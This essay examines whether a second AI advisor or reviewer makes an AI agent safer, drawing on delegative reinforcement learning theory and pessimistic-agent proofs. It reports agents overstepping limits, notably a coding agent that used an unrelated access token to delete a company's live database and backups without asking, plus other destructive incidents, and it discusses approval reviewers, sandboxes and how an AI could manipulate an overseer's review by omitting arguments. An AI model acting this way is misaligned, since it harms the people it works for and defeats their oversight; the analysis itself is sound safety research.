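# Why an AI advisor that fails where the agent fails adds little safety

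## What an advisor is supposed to do for an agent

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, filling in forms or moving money. Today it is usually a large language model with access to software tools. An advisor is a person or a second system that the agent can consult before it acts. Researchers also call the agent a robot, learner or executor, and the advisor a mentor or expert. The agent will get some decisions wrong, and the advisor is there to get those decisions right.

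In the theory, the advisor is typically a human. In commercial products, it is now often another AI. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a tool that lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one mid-task, and GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a critic built into a coding agent available on every Copilot plan. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second agent can give the approvals that a person used to give. So anyone who runs an agent on real systems may have to decide whether such an advisor counts as a safeguard.

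### One deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, also removed the backups. The agent had been doing routine work in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for trials, when it hit a credential mismatch. It did not ask the founder, Jer Crane, what to do. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, it found an access token in an unrelated file and went ahead with the call.

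According to text the agent generated afterwards, some of which Gizmodo printed, it had guessed that deleting a staging volume (a unit of cloud storage) would affect only staging, and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. A language model's later explanations are weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but this one is consistent with the agent not having asked Crane. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the lost data from off-site copies, as Particle.news noted in *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

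Even if the agent could have consulted a second AI before making the call, that would have saved the database only if the agent had chosen to ask, and it had gone ahead as if there were nothing to ask about. The second AI would also have had to know, or find out, that the volume was not confined to staging. If it had been the same model, or one with much the same training, it might easily have made the same assumption and approved the deletion.

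### Mistakes that cannot be undone

PocketOS got its data back, but a blockchain transfer can't be reversed. In February 2026, the autonomous trading agent Lobstar Wilde sent its whole holding of one token, worth $441,000, to a social media user who had asked for a small donation, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). Fortune (2025) covered a Replit agent that reportedly wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Another agent reportedly erased the finished season of a television show weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

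Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, explain why an agent's failures differ from a chatbot's wrong answer. A reader can spot a wrong answer and discard it before anything outside the conversation changes. An agent's actions change the world, and an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later. An agent also tends to fill gaps with assumptions without recording them, so a person has no chance to step in, and the agent builds its next steps on those assumptions as if they were fact. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) therefore recommends that people who give a coding agent a chain of requests check each result before making the next request.

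Machines usually learn by trying things and keeping what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every behaviour, which is acceptable only if every mistake is recoverable. An agent that can learn about an action only by taking it can't tell beforehand whether the action will be very good or ruinous. Much of the theory either assumes that fatal mistakes don't exist or resets the world after each trial. Kosoy (2019) objects in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that neither assumption suits surgery or controlling a spaceship, where a wrong action can lead into what Kosoy calls a trap, a state from which the lost value can never be recovered. Practice in a simulator helps only as far as the simulator resembles the real environment.

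An agent has to learn which actions are fatal from something other than its own experience. Kosoy observes that this knowledge exists for any task people can already do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as a specification. It is easier to let the agent ask. Kosoy traces the phrase "ask for help" to work by Clouse in 1997, and people already handle dangerous work this way. Plaut and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over from a robotic car.

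Relying on an advisor assumes that the advisor knows which actions would be disastrous. A surgeon is a useful advisor because the surgeon already knows which cut would kill the patient, but a second AI in the same role may not.

### Right or wrong, sure or unsure

An agent that is allowed to ask for help also needs a way to decide when to ask, as Plaut and colleagues stress. A help request means handing a decision to the advisor or seeking its advice, and a help rule determines when the agent makes one. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) sets out the simplest kind of help rule, in which the agent estimates how likely its decision is to be right and asks if the estimate falls below a threshold. The worse a mistake is compared with the burden of asking, the higher the threshold should be. If the threshold is very high, the agent asks about every decision and saves nobody any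 work.

Other rules for when an agent should ask for help ignore its confidence. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would have the agent pause whenever an operation lacks something it requires, for example when a payroll tool needs an amount the user hasn't given, or when the next step would commit the user to something they haven't approved. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision to a separate controller, which relies on observable signs such as error messages.

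Every system has a competence boundary between the cases it handles reliably and those it does not. The PocketOS agent was presumably inside its boundary when it edited code and outside it when it had to work out which environments a storage volume served. Ideally, an agent would ask for help in every case outside its boundary and in none inside it. A help rule based on the agent's confidence can only approximate this, because it relies on the agent's own estimate of where the boundary lies, and that estimate comes from the same training as its mistakes. In a confident error, the agent makes a wrong decision without any sign of doubt that would trigger a help request.

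Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the usual scoring of agents encourages confident errors, which is a reason to expect them from current agents even apart from how well those agents estimate their own abilities. A benchmark that counts completed tasks gives full credit to an agent that guesses a missing value correctly, while an agent that stops to ask uses up turns and may score nothing. Human raters also tend to prefer a confident answer that finishes the job, and training on their ratings passes that preference on to the model.

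An agent is "sure" if it would act without asking for help and "unsure" if it would ask. These terms describe its behaviour, not what, if anything, it feels. When the agent is right and sure, it acts and needs no advisor. When it is right but unsure, it asks, which takes time and money and carries a small risk that a bad advisor will talk it out of a good decision. When it is wrong and unsure, asking can prevent the mistake, provided the advisor knows better. When it is wrong and sure, it doesn't ask, so even the best advisor can't help unless something other than the agent's doubt brings the advisor in.

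The same four states apply to the advisor, which counts as sure if it returns an answer or an approval without flagging doubt. The table pairs each agent state with each advisor state. The rows where the agent is sure apply only if an outside rule forces it to consult the advisor, since it would not have asked on its own.

| | Advisor right and sure | Advisor right but unsure | Advisor wrong but unsure | Advisor wrong and sure |
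|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right and sure (asks only if forced) | Nothing changes | Perhaps a delay | A delay, perhaps a good action lost | The advisor opposes a good action |
| Agent right but unsure (asks) | The doubt goes away | **Both unsure: no reliable answer** | **Both unsure: no reliable answer** | The agent may drop a good decision |
| Agent wrong but unsure (asks) | The advisor corrects the error | **Both unsure: no reliable answer** | **Both unsure: no reliable answer** | The error stands, or another replaces it |
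| Agent wrong and sure (asks only if forced) | The advisor can correct the error | The advisor's doubt can stop the action | The advisor's doubt can stop the action | **Both wrong and sure: the error can go through** |

If the agent and the advisor are both wrong and sure, forcing the agent to consult on every action may make no difference, because the advisor will not object. A set of such cases is a shared blind spot, while a single case that both get wrong, with or without doubt, is a joint error. An action in a shared blind spot looks like a success in the log, which shows a decision, a review and an approval, so a person reading it has more reason to trust the action than if the agent had acted alone.

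When the agent and the advisor are both unsure, an advisor that has to return something may give its best guess without mentioning its doubt, and the agent then proceeds. The system should instead have a third party who can settle the matter or a safe default, which is an action, such as stopping, that it takes when no reliable answer is available. Many tasks have a safe default. For example, an agent that is unsure whether to delete a database can leave it in place, and the database will still be there tomorrow. Other tasks have none, such as driving in the fast lane, where a car cannot simply stop.

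The unmarked cell where the agent is wrong but unsure and the advisor is wrong but sure also matters. The help rule works as intended in this case because the agent is rightly unsure, but the advisor then removes that doubt.

### Deferral and comparison

The effect of a wrong answer from the advisor depends on how the system uses it. In deferral, the agent takes the advisor's answer. Kosoy's setting is the pure form of this, because when the agent delegates, the advisor chooses the action, which affects the world just as if the agent had taken it. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studies deferral between two AIs, where a junior agent that expects to fail transfers control to a stronger model partway through its reasoning.

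When an advisor is used for comparison, the system checks the agent's own decision against the advisor's judgment. The action proceeds if they agree, and otherwise the system stops it or sends it to a third party. The Codex feature described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* works roughly like this. The main agent works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. To cross that boundary, it must request approval from a separate reviewer agent, which looks at a compact transcript and the exact request, then approves or denies it. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user, and a run of denials ends the turn.

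Deferral replaces the agent's answer with the advisor's, so it can correct a wrong decision, and only the advisor's mistakes matter in the cases the agent hands over. Comparison cannot correct a decision without further help, because a disagreement shows that at least one of the two is wrong but not which one. It does tolerate a poorer advisor, because a wrong action goes through only if both choose it. If the agent tries to delete the wrong volume and the advisor mistakenly picks a different one, the disagreement still stops the deletion. Comparison can also catch confident errors, because it does not depend on the agent being unsure. How many it catches depends on what the reviewer sees. OpenAI's reviewer sees only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so anything the agent is already allowed to do inside the sandbox goes ahead without review.

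Many products fall between deferral and comparison. In the systems that Sowietzki and colleagues study, the advisor returns guidance in ordinary language and the agent stays in charge, so whether the agent uses the guidance at all is a separate question. The critic in GitHub's tool returns a short list of concerns, and the agent decides what to change. This may improve the work a good deal, but it is not comparison in the sense above, because an objection that the agent can overrule does not stop it from acting. For safety purposes, it is closer to deferral with the option of ignoring the advisor.

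### The claim and how to check it

An AI advisor makes an agent safer only when the agent is wrong, the advisor gets involved, and the advisor does not make the same mistake. Such cases are rare if the two systems have the same weak spots, and rarest among confident errors, where nothing prompts the agent to ask. GitHub gives much the same reason for choosing its critic from a different model family, explaining that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots because it has the same training.

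AI advisors can still be useful. Some of an agent's mistakes are slips, which a second look will often catch even if the same model takes it. A stronger model may also handle nearly everything that a weaker one gets wrong. But a stronger advisor that makes fewer mistakes on average can still fail in the few cases where the agent is about to do something irreversible. One can measure how much a particular advisor's mistakes overlap with a particular agent's.

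An evaluation of an AI advisor should start with the mathematical proofs that asking for help makes an agent safe, because people cite them in support of advisors in general. Each proof assumes something about the advisor. The guarantee in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), for instance, depends on mentors that never cause the bad event themselves. If an AI advisor does not meet a proof's assumption, the proof does not apply to it, and its safety benefit has to be estimated from how many errors the agent makes, how many of them reach the advisor, and how many of those the advisor also gets wrong. This requires testing whether the agent asks when it is wrong, how often the two models make the same mistakes, and whether the advisor corrects or approves a bad plan. The results can be used to choose between advisors and to decide which actions should never depend on the agent's own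 decision to ask.

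## What delegative reinforcement learning demands of the advisor

In delegative reinforcement learning, an agent hands some of its decisions to an advisor while it learns an unfamiliar environment. Kosoy proved that such an agent can do almost as well as if it had known the environment from the start, even when the environment contains traps. The proof assumes that the advisor meets two conditions, both short enough to compare with a real advisor. Other guarantees, such as those for pessimistic agents or those that measure regret against the advisor, rely on somewhat different conditions.

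### The setting

Kosoy models the environment as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Every state has a reward between 0 and 1. The agent can see which state it is in and knows the rewards, but it doesn't know the probabilities.

Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay. The agent's horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to it, is 1/(1−γ), or 100 steps when γ = 0.99. Kosoy scales the discounted total to lie between 0 and 1. Regret is the gap between the total the best possible policy would get on average and the total the agent gets.

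Discounting also lets us define a trap exactly. An action enters a trap if, as the horizon grows without limit, the best total still achievable after it approaches a lower value than the best total achievable after some other action. For example, an agent enters a trap when it destroys the only copy of something it will always need. An hour's delay is never a trap, because an hour is a negligible share of a long enough horizon.

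On each step, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor. When it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and the resulting state. It gets no explanation or warning, so it can learn what the advisor knows only from the advisor's actions.

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs a guess about how the world works with a guess about how the advisor behaves in it. The theorem assumes that one of these hypotheses is true.

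### Two worlds that look the same

Kosoy uses a small example to show why the agent needs help. The agent begins in a state with reward 1 and can take action a or action b. In the a-safe world, it stays in that state as long as it takes a, but taking b once sends it to a state with reward 0, where it remains forever whatever it does. The b-safe world is the same with the two actions swapped.

Before its first move, the agent can observe nothing that distinguishes these worlds. Whether it opens with a or b, it loses nearly everything in the world where the other action is the safe one. Randomising doesn't help, because whatever odds it chooses, its chances of ruin in the two worlds add up to at least 1. A cleverer algorithm doesn't help either, because the agent can only tell the worlds apart by taking an action that could ruin it.

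An advisor who knows which world the agent is in can resolve the agent's uncertainty with one action. The agent then has to recognize when it needs that action, and stop asking for help once it has learned enough.

### How the agent decides when to ask

Kosoy's algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling, a standard method in which an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. It works like this:

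1. The agent gives every hypothesis on the list the same probability.
2. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws one hypothesis according to the current probabilities.
3. On each step, it works out which action would be best if the drawn hypothesis were true.
4. It compares that action with every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor has some chance of taking the action under all of them, the agent takes it. If there is even one under which the advisor would never take it, the agent delegates.
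5. It updates the probabilities in light of the new state and, if it delegated, of the advisor's action.
6. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold, η.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the comparison in step 4, and delegates when none does. Dropping unlikely hypotheses lets it take calculated risks. Otherwise, a single far-fetched hypothesis could keep it asking about the same action.

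Under the help rule in step 4, the agent treats an action as permitted if the advisor might take it, without checking whether the action would do harm.

In the two-world example, the list would hold the pairs "a is safe and the advisor takes a" and "b is safe and the advisor takes b". Suppose the world is a-safe, and the agent draws the correct pair and proposes a. Under the other pair the advisor would never take a, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes a, which rules out the other pair, and the agent then takes a on every later step without asking again. If the agent had drawn the wrong pair and proposed b, it would also have delegated, so in either case one help request solves a problem that no algorithm could solve alone.

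### What makes an advisor sane

Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane, where ε is a number between 0 and 1, if it meets two conditions in every state.

- **No traps:** every action that the advisor has any chance of taking is one that does not enter a trap.
- **Some chance of the best:** among the actions that are optimal over a long horizon, there is at least one that the advisor takes with probability greater than ε.

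This standard allows an advisor to perform poorly but not to have any chance of entering a trap. If the environment has no traps, an advisor that picks actions uniformly at random is sane as long as ε is less than one divided by the number of actions, even though an agent that always delegated to it might do badly forever. But an advisor with a one-in-a-billion chance of entering a trap in a single state is not sane.

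The proof uses the no-traps condition twice. The agent acts without asking only after establishing that the advisor might take the same action under every surviving hypothesis. If the true hypothesis is among them, the real advisor might take that action too, and a sane advisor never takes an action that enters a trap, so the action is safe. When the agent delegates, the advisor's action is safe for the same reason. In both cases, the agent can still achieve the best long-run value, and each mistake loses only a limited amount of value.

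The best-action condition limits the number of help requests. Suppose the agent delegates because the hypotheses disagree about its proposed action. Since it has dropped every hypothesis with probability below η, it assigns probability at least η to hypotheses under which the advisor takes this action with probability above ε, and at least η to hypotheses under which the advisor never takes it. The advisor's choice is therefore evidence for one group or the other. Kosoy shows that each delegation removes, on average, uncertainty of at least order ηε. The agent starts with uncertainty ln N, so it can delegate only about ln N/(ηε) times. An advisor that was always safe but never took the best action would not guarantee this limit.

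Both arguments pass through the advisor's actual behaviour in the actual world. The agent needs no understanding of danger beyond that.

### A hundred answers for a hundred million steps

Kosoy chooses η and the interval length T to suit the horizon. Regret, measured in steps' worth of reward without the scaling, is then at most of order (1−γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is at most of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). Both bounds grow more slowly than the horizon, so the agent's losses and its delegations become smaller relative to the horizon as it lengthens.

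If the horizon is 10^8 steps (1−γ = 10^−8) and we ignore the constants, the agent loses about 10^6 steps' worth of reward, or 1 percent of the total. It delegates about 100 times. The threshold η is about 0.01, and each interval lasts about 100 steps.

Kosoy's bounds also contain constant factors that depend on the number of hypotheses, the number of actions and ε. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, these factors multiply the delegations by about 380 and the regret by at least 70. The agent might then delegate about 38,000 times, which is still less than one step in 2,500. The bound on regret rises from 0.01 to more than 0.7, on a scale where 1 means losing everything, so it guarantees very little at this horizon. Lowering it to about 0.07 would take a horizon 10,000 times longer.

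With or without the constants, nearly every step the agent takes on its own depends on a small number of the advisor's answers. If the advisor is sane, a surgeon who answers a hundred questions makes a hundred million steps safe. Needing so few answers also weakens one common reason for choosing an AI as the advisor, that people's time is expensive, because a person can give a hundred answers.

The same leverage applies to a wrong answer, because the agent has no way to treat it differently from a right one.

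### An advisor that gets b wrong

In the a-safe world, where b is the trap, an advisor might wrongly treat b as the safe action. The agent would still have the same hypotheses as before, find that they disagree, and delegate, as the help rule intends. The advisor would then take b, trapping the agent permanently and losing it almost everything on its first move. Tossing a coin would have given the agent an even chance of avoiding the trap.

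The observation also rules out both of the agent's hypotheses. If a were safe and the advisor took a, the advisor would never have taken b. If b were safe and the advisor took b, b would never have led to the bad state. Kosoy notes that the next update would then involve dividing by zero, and that the algorithm may do anything from there, such as returning to equal probabilities. Within the theorem this is harmless, because it can happen only if the agent has dropped the true hypothesis, which is unlikely, but here the agent's hypotheses never included the true one.

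There are four ways to combine the two worlds with an advisor that always takes a or always takes b, and Kosoy's theorem admits two of them:

| | Advisor takes a | Advisor takes b |
|---|---|---|
| a is safe, b is a trap | Sane: may be on the list | Not sane: the theorem excludes it |
| b is safe, a is a trap | Not sane: the theorem excludes it | Sane: may be on the list |

The theorem requires the advisor in every pair on the list to be sane for the world in that pair. If the advisor gets b wrong, the true pair is the top right cell, so the theorem does not apply and its bounds give no information about what the agent will do.

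The outcome is worse in one respect if the harm takes time to appear. Suppose that in the a-safe world b enters the trap only one time in a thousand, and the rest of the example is unchanged. A sane advisor must still avoid b, since taking it gives up some long-run value for nothing. The agent delegates, the advisor takes b, and probably nothing bad happens. The agent now has strong evidence for the pair "b is safe and the advisor takes b", which predicted this result, and none for the alternative, which it drops. It then takes b on every step. With only one hypothesis left, it has no disagreement between hypotheses to resolve, so it never asks for help again. The chance that it completes a thousand steps with full reward and without entering the trap is about 37 percent. Over 10^8 steps, the chance of avoiding the trap is effectively zero.

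A wrong answer therefore spoils the decision that the agent asked about. It also leads the agent to conclude that b is permitted and to stop asking about b.

Adding the missing pair, "a is safe and the advisor takes b", to the list would break the theorem's assumption. It also wouldn't improve the agent's conduct, since the agent treats the advisor's willingness to take b as permission under that pair too. A smarter help rule wouldn't be enough either. If the agent has to allow both for a world where the advisor is right to take b and for one where the advisor is wrong to take it, seeing the advisor take b doesn't help it determine which world it is in, so it is in the same position as in the original example with no advisor. The agent needs another source of information, such as a second advisor that makes different mistakes.

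A real AI advisor would rarely be wrong about everything in this way. It might behave well in 999 states out of 1,000 and enter a trap in the other. It would still not be sane, and the agent would learn to copy it in the bad state as readily as in the others. The resulting harm depends on how often the agent reaches that state, which has to be measured because the theorem doesn't address it.

### When the agent has no doubt

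Now suppose the advisor is perfect but the agent's list of hypotheses is wrong. The world is a-safe, but under every hypothesis on the list, b is the safe action and the advisor would take it. The hypotheses may differ in other ways. The agent draws one of them, proposes b, and checks b against the rest. Under all of them the advisor might take b, so the agent takes it without consulting the real advisor, who would have taken a, and falls into the trap.

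The agent measures doubt only by disagreement among its hypotheses, so it will be confidently wrong when they all share a false belief. Kosoy's theorem excludes this case by assuming that one of the hypotheses is true, but the algorithm cannot check this. Even if the agent starts with the true hypothesis, it may drop it after a run of misleading evidence. Kosoy bounds the probability of this at η(N−1), which is 1 percent for two hypotheses and η = 0.01.

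A language model has no explicit list of hypotheses, so the comparison with real agents is loose. But if the PocketOS agent gave no weight to the possibility that a staging volume also served the live system, it would have had no reason to ask about it.

The agent and advisor can also share a false belief. Then the agent usually takes action b without asking. If some unrelated doubt leads it to ask, the advisor also takes b, and the agent's remaining doubt disappears.

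### How the demand on the advisor shrank

Kosoy developed the sane advisor while trying to require less of the advisor. This work began with *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which the agent knows neither the environment nor the rewards, and the advisor knows both. That advisor doesn't have to be perfect. It may be a "soft maximiser", which takes an action less often the more value the action would lose, but it must become more careful as the horizon grows.

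In a comment, Kosoy gave an example with three actions: one enters a trap, one earns nothing and one earns the full reward. For a horizon of t steps, the advisor's probability of taking the trap action must shrink faster than e^(−t^(2/3)). The advisor can spend about half its steps on the action that earns nothing, so it gets only about half of the possible value. By watching the advisor, the agent learns to take the rewarding action every time and gets nearly all of the value. So even in this early version, the agent could do far better than its advisor, provided the advisor almost never took the trap action.

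Kosoy called the assumption unrealistic, since it requires an advisor that in some sense knows the true environment, but argued that one can't just drop it. If an action is a trap in one world and necessary for success in another, and the agent can't observe beforehand which world it is in, no method can guarantee a good result. The post therefore gives a second result for an advisor that has only beliefs about the environment. If the agent assumes those beliefs are well calibrated, it will come to act as well as possible according to them. Kosoy considered this arguably the best one could expect. It is a reasonable goal for a designer who wants an agent to act on the designer's own best judgment. But when an AI advisor is added as a safeguard and is mistaken about a danger, acting as well as possible by its beliefs means acting on that mistake.

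A few months later, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) replaced the soft maximiser with slightly different versions of the two conditions described above. The advisor no longer had to favour good actions over mediocre ones, only to avoid catastrophe and keep some chance of taking a nearly optimal action. But the agent now had to see the rewards directly, the result covered only finite Markov decision processes, and the regret over n steps grew as n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3). Kosoy still judged the requirement unrealistic for human advisors, because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. That makes it useless for Kosoy's main purpose, an AI that prevents disasters its operators can't prevent.

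*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (November 2017) addresses that problem. It divides the uncorrupted states of the world into safe ones and dangerous ones, in which a catastrophe strikes at some rate. The advisor must be sane in safe states, but in dangerous states it is allowed to lose long-term value slowly. If the agent can end the danger quickly enough relative to that loss, it will do so with probability close to 1, even when the advisor alone would fail with probability close to 1.

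This is the most encouraging result for anyone with an imperfect advisor, though it covers only some imperfections. The advisor can be too slow or too indecisive to avert a disaster, but it must have some chance of taking the actions that would avert it, and the leak must be small. An advisor that firmly believes the dangerous action is the safe one meets neither condition. Moreover, the 2019 paper proves its theorem for the strict version, in which the advisor never enters a trap.

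In Kosoy's view, the theory extends to many environments beyond finite Markov decision processes, but it can't cover every environment if the advisor is only required to be sane. In Kosoy's counterexample, the agent can take actions a or b as often as it likes, but it earns nothing until it takes a third action, c. It then earns rewards for as long as it waited, at a rate set by the share of its earlier choices that were a in one world, or b in another. One wrong choice loses only about a single step's reward, which isn't catastrophic, so an advisor who tosses a coin between a and b and takes c at the right time fits the spirit of sanity. But because that advisor behaves identically in both worlds, the agent can't tell them apart until it has taken c, and by then its earlier choices have fixed the rewards. Real projects contain many decisions like this, each of them minor at the time.

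### Why such an advisor should exist

In an early forum discussion of this work, a reader asked Kosoy why it assumes an advisor who can avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take the best one. Such an advisor would need good judgment about much of what the AI was doing, including the AI's picture of the world, since that determines which actions are catastrophic.

Kosoy's reply partly agreed. It may be reasonable to assume that a person acts sanely when left alone, but not when they have to take over from an AI halfway through a task. Even if the AI has behaved exactly as the person would have, the person can't see the reasoning behind its steps, so they can't continue the same plan. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a kind of diary of their reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. An agent that learns from this advisor would have to keep the diary too, and the advisor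 could read it before taking over.

The reader wasn't satisfied, and objected that an AI might be carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor with an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy answered that an advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so the agent wouldn't either. Someone else raised the case of a gadget that the advisor doesn't recognise as a self-replicating robot, and Kosoy answered similarly that the advisor won't do something complicated that they don't understand. Kosoy conceded that the diary is not a sufficient defence against manipulation, since an AI could write down every argument for a plan and leave out the arguments against it. When the same critic suggested that the method is mainly a way to make human review of the AI's actions more efficient, Kosoy more or less agreed that this was true of the current version.

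That last concession fits the mathematics, because the algorithm reduces how often it needs the advisor's judgment but can't supply that judgment itself. Kosoy's defence of the advisor is plausible for a person who knows the job, has a long record of not causing disasters, and will usually refuse to approve a plan they can't follow. The defence depends on that refusal. Current language models will answer almost any request, including requests about systems they have misunderstood, and a model that misreads a plan in the same way as the agent will have no trouble following the agent's diary. Relying on Kosoy's theorem with an AI advisor would require evidence that the AI never takes a ruinous action in any state the agent might bring to it.

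## What pessimistic agents and mentor-based online learning demand of the advisor

Kosoy's theorem does not apply if the advisor is not sane, for example if it would take the trap action in the two-world example. Other researchers have proved guarantees that require much less of the advisor, whom they call the mentor. Most of these theorems still hold when the mentor is careless or mistaken, because they either compare the agent with the mentor or leave out the steps on which the mentor chooses the action. In both cases, the guarantee does not protect against the mentor's mistakes.

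### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show why an agent shouldn't explore a dangerous world by itself. An agent that eventually acts optimally in every environment a computer could simulate can never stop trying things, because one more attempt at anything might open the way to maximal reward. If nothing in the real environment gives near-maximal reward forever, the agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to. They propose letting a mentor do the exploring. The mentor needn't be an expert, and it may be an existing AI agent, provided the designers trust it not to cause the harm they fear.

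*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds a safeguard inside the agent. The agent starts with a list of world-models, each a guess about how the environment responds to actions. The list may be infinite, and a model may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent never needs to see the same state twice. It updates the probability of each model as evidence comes in. Before acting, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β. A policy's pessimistic value is its expected reward in whichever of those models is worst for it, and the agent follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

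Suppose an agent must decide whether to delete a storage volume, and outcomes are scored from 0 to 1. The agent assigns 90 percent probability to model A, in which only staging uses the volume, so deleting it scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0.6. It assigns 8 percent to model B, in which the live system also uses the volume, so deleting it scores 0 and leaving it scores 0.6. It assigns the remaining 2 percent to model C, in which a fault in the volume will bring everything down unless someone deletes it, so deleting it scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0.

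| β | Models it considers | Worst case if it deletes | Worst case if it leaves the volume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | A | 0.8 | 0.6 | It prefers to delete |
| 0.95 | A and B | 0 | 0.6 | It prefers to leave the volume |
| 0.99 | A, B and C | 0 | 0 | It hands the decision to the mentor |

The last row follows from the help rule. The agent defers to the mentor whenever the pessimistic value is zero, meaning that every plan might be ruinous. Otherwise, it randomly draws one world-model and one mentor-model (a guess about the mentor's policy) from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value plus random positive noise, the mentor chooses the action. For example, with a pessimistic value of 0.5, a sampled value of 0.8 and noise spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15 percent chance of deferring.

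The agent therefore asks the mentor when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own cautious plan, or when the agent has no plan it considers safe. As the table shows, making the agent more pessimistic can move a decision from the agent to the mentor.

### As good as the mentor, from wherever the agent stands

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's, and the probability of a help request goes to zero. They assume that the true environment is on the agent's list, that the mentor's real policy is on the agent's list of mentor-models, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, but they make no assumption about how good the mentor is.

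The agent performs at least as well as the mentor and can do better. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor tosses a fair coin, which averages 3/4. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Both results describe what happens in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes. By "at least as well as the mentor", Cohen and Hutter mean a comparison of the two policies from the agent's current situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that comparisons like this ignore past errors. An agent that has already fallen into a trap matches the mentor, because the mentor could do no better from inside the same trap. Protection against ruin therefore has to come from Cohen and Hutter's other theorem.

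### Respecting precedent

They call it the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Let E be any event that a program could detect within the computing limits of the agent's world-models, such as deleting a volume that the live system uses. The theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. If E has never happened, the agent will not be the one to make it happen first, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)).

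Here μ is the true world and w(μ) is the agent's starting probability for it. The imaginary world μ_E is identical to μ except that all reward stops forever once E happens. The constant c_E is the starting probability of μ_E divided by that of μ, so c_E w(μ) is the agent's starting probability for μ_E.

The proof relies on μ and μ_E making identical predictions until E happens. Until then, no evidence can separate them, so their probabilities rise and fall together. As long as μ_E is among the models the agent considers, any plan that begins by causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers a plan with a worst case above zero, or defers to the mentor if there isn't one.

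Misleading evidence could lower the probability of the true model, and that of μ_E with it, until μ_E drops out of the set. A standard inequality limits this risk. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten, and the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth is at most one in a hundred.

Suppose the agent initially assigns μ_E a probability of 0.01. With β = 0.99 the bound is zero, because the agent may leave out a model with that probability. With β = 0.999, the agent leaves out μ_E only if its probability falls tenfold, so the bound is 0.9. With β = 0.9999, the probability must fall a hundredfold, so the bound is 0.99.

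More complicated events need a higher β. If the agent's prior halves for each extra bit of program needed to describe a world, an event that takes 20 bits to describe has a c_E of about one in a million. Then β must be within about 10^−8 of 1 to guarantee a probability of 0.99, even if the agent starts out nearly certain of μ. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which the mentor takes every action, since the evidence could raise the agent's belief in the true world a good deal.

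Neither the agent nor its designers need to know that E is bad, or even be able to define it. This makes the theorem unusually strong against the agent's own blind spots, since the agent avoids deleting a live volume for the first time for the same reason that it avoids any other unprecedented event. But nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of world-models.

### What still rests on the mentor

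Pessimism protects only the steps on which the agent chooses the action. If the mentor chooses, E may happen and the theorem still holds. Cohen and Hutter get from the theorem to safety by explicitly adding a separate premise that the designers trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe.

An AI mentor can break that premise without anyone noticing. Let E be "deleting a storage volume without checking which systems use it". A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do this. But suppose it defers to a mentor model that assumes staging volumes serve only staging. The mentor deletes one unchecked, and this time the assumption is true. Reward continues as before, which rules out μ_E, because μ_E predicted no reward from that moment on. The agent's belief in μ_E drops to zero. The theorem then no longer protects against E, and the agent could delete the next volume unchecked.

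A very pessimistic agent might still avoid doing E a second time, since "E happens twice" is a separate event that it initially considers less likely. But a mentor who keeps making the mistake sets a precedent for that too.

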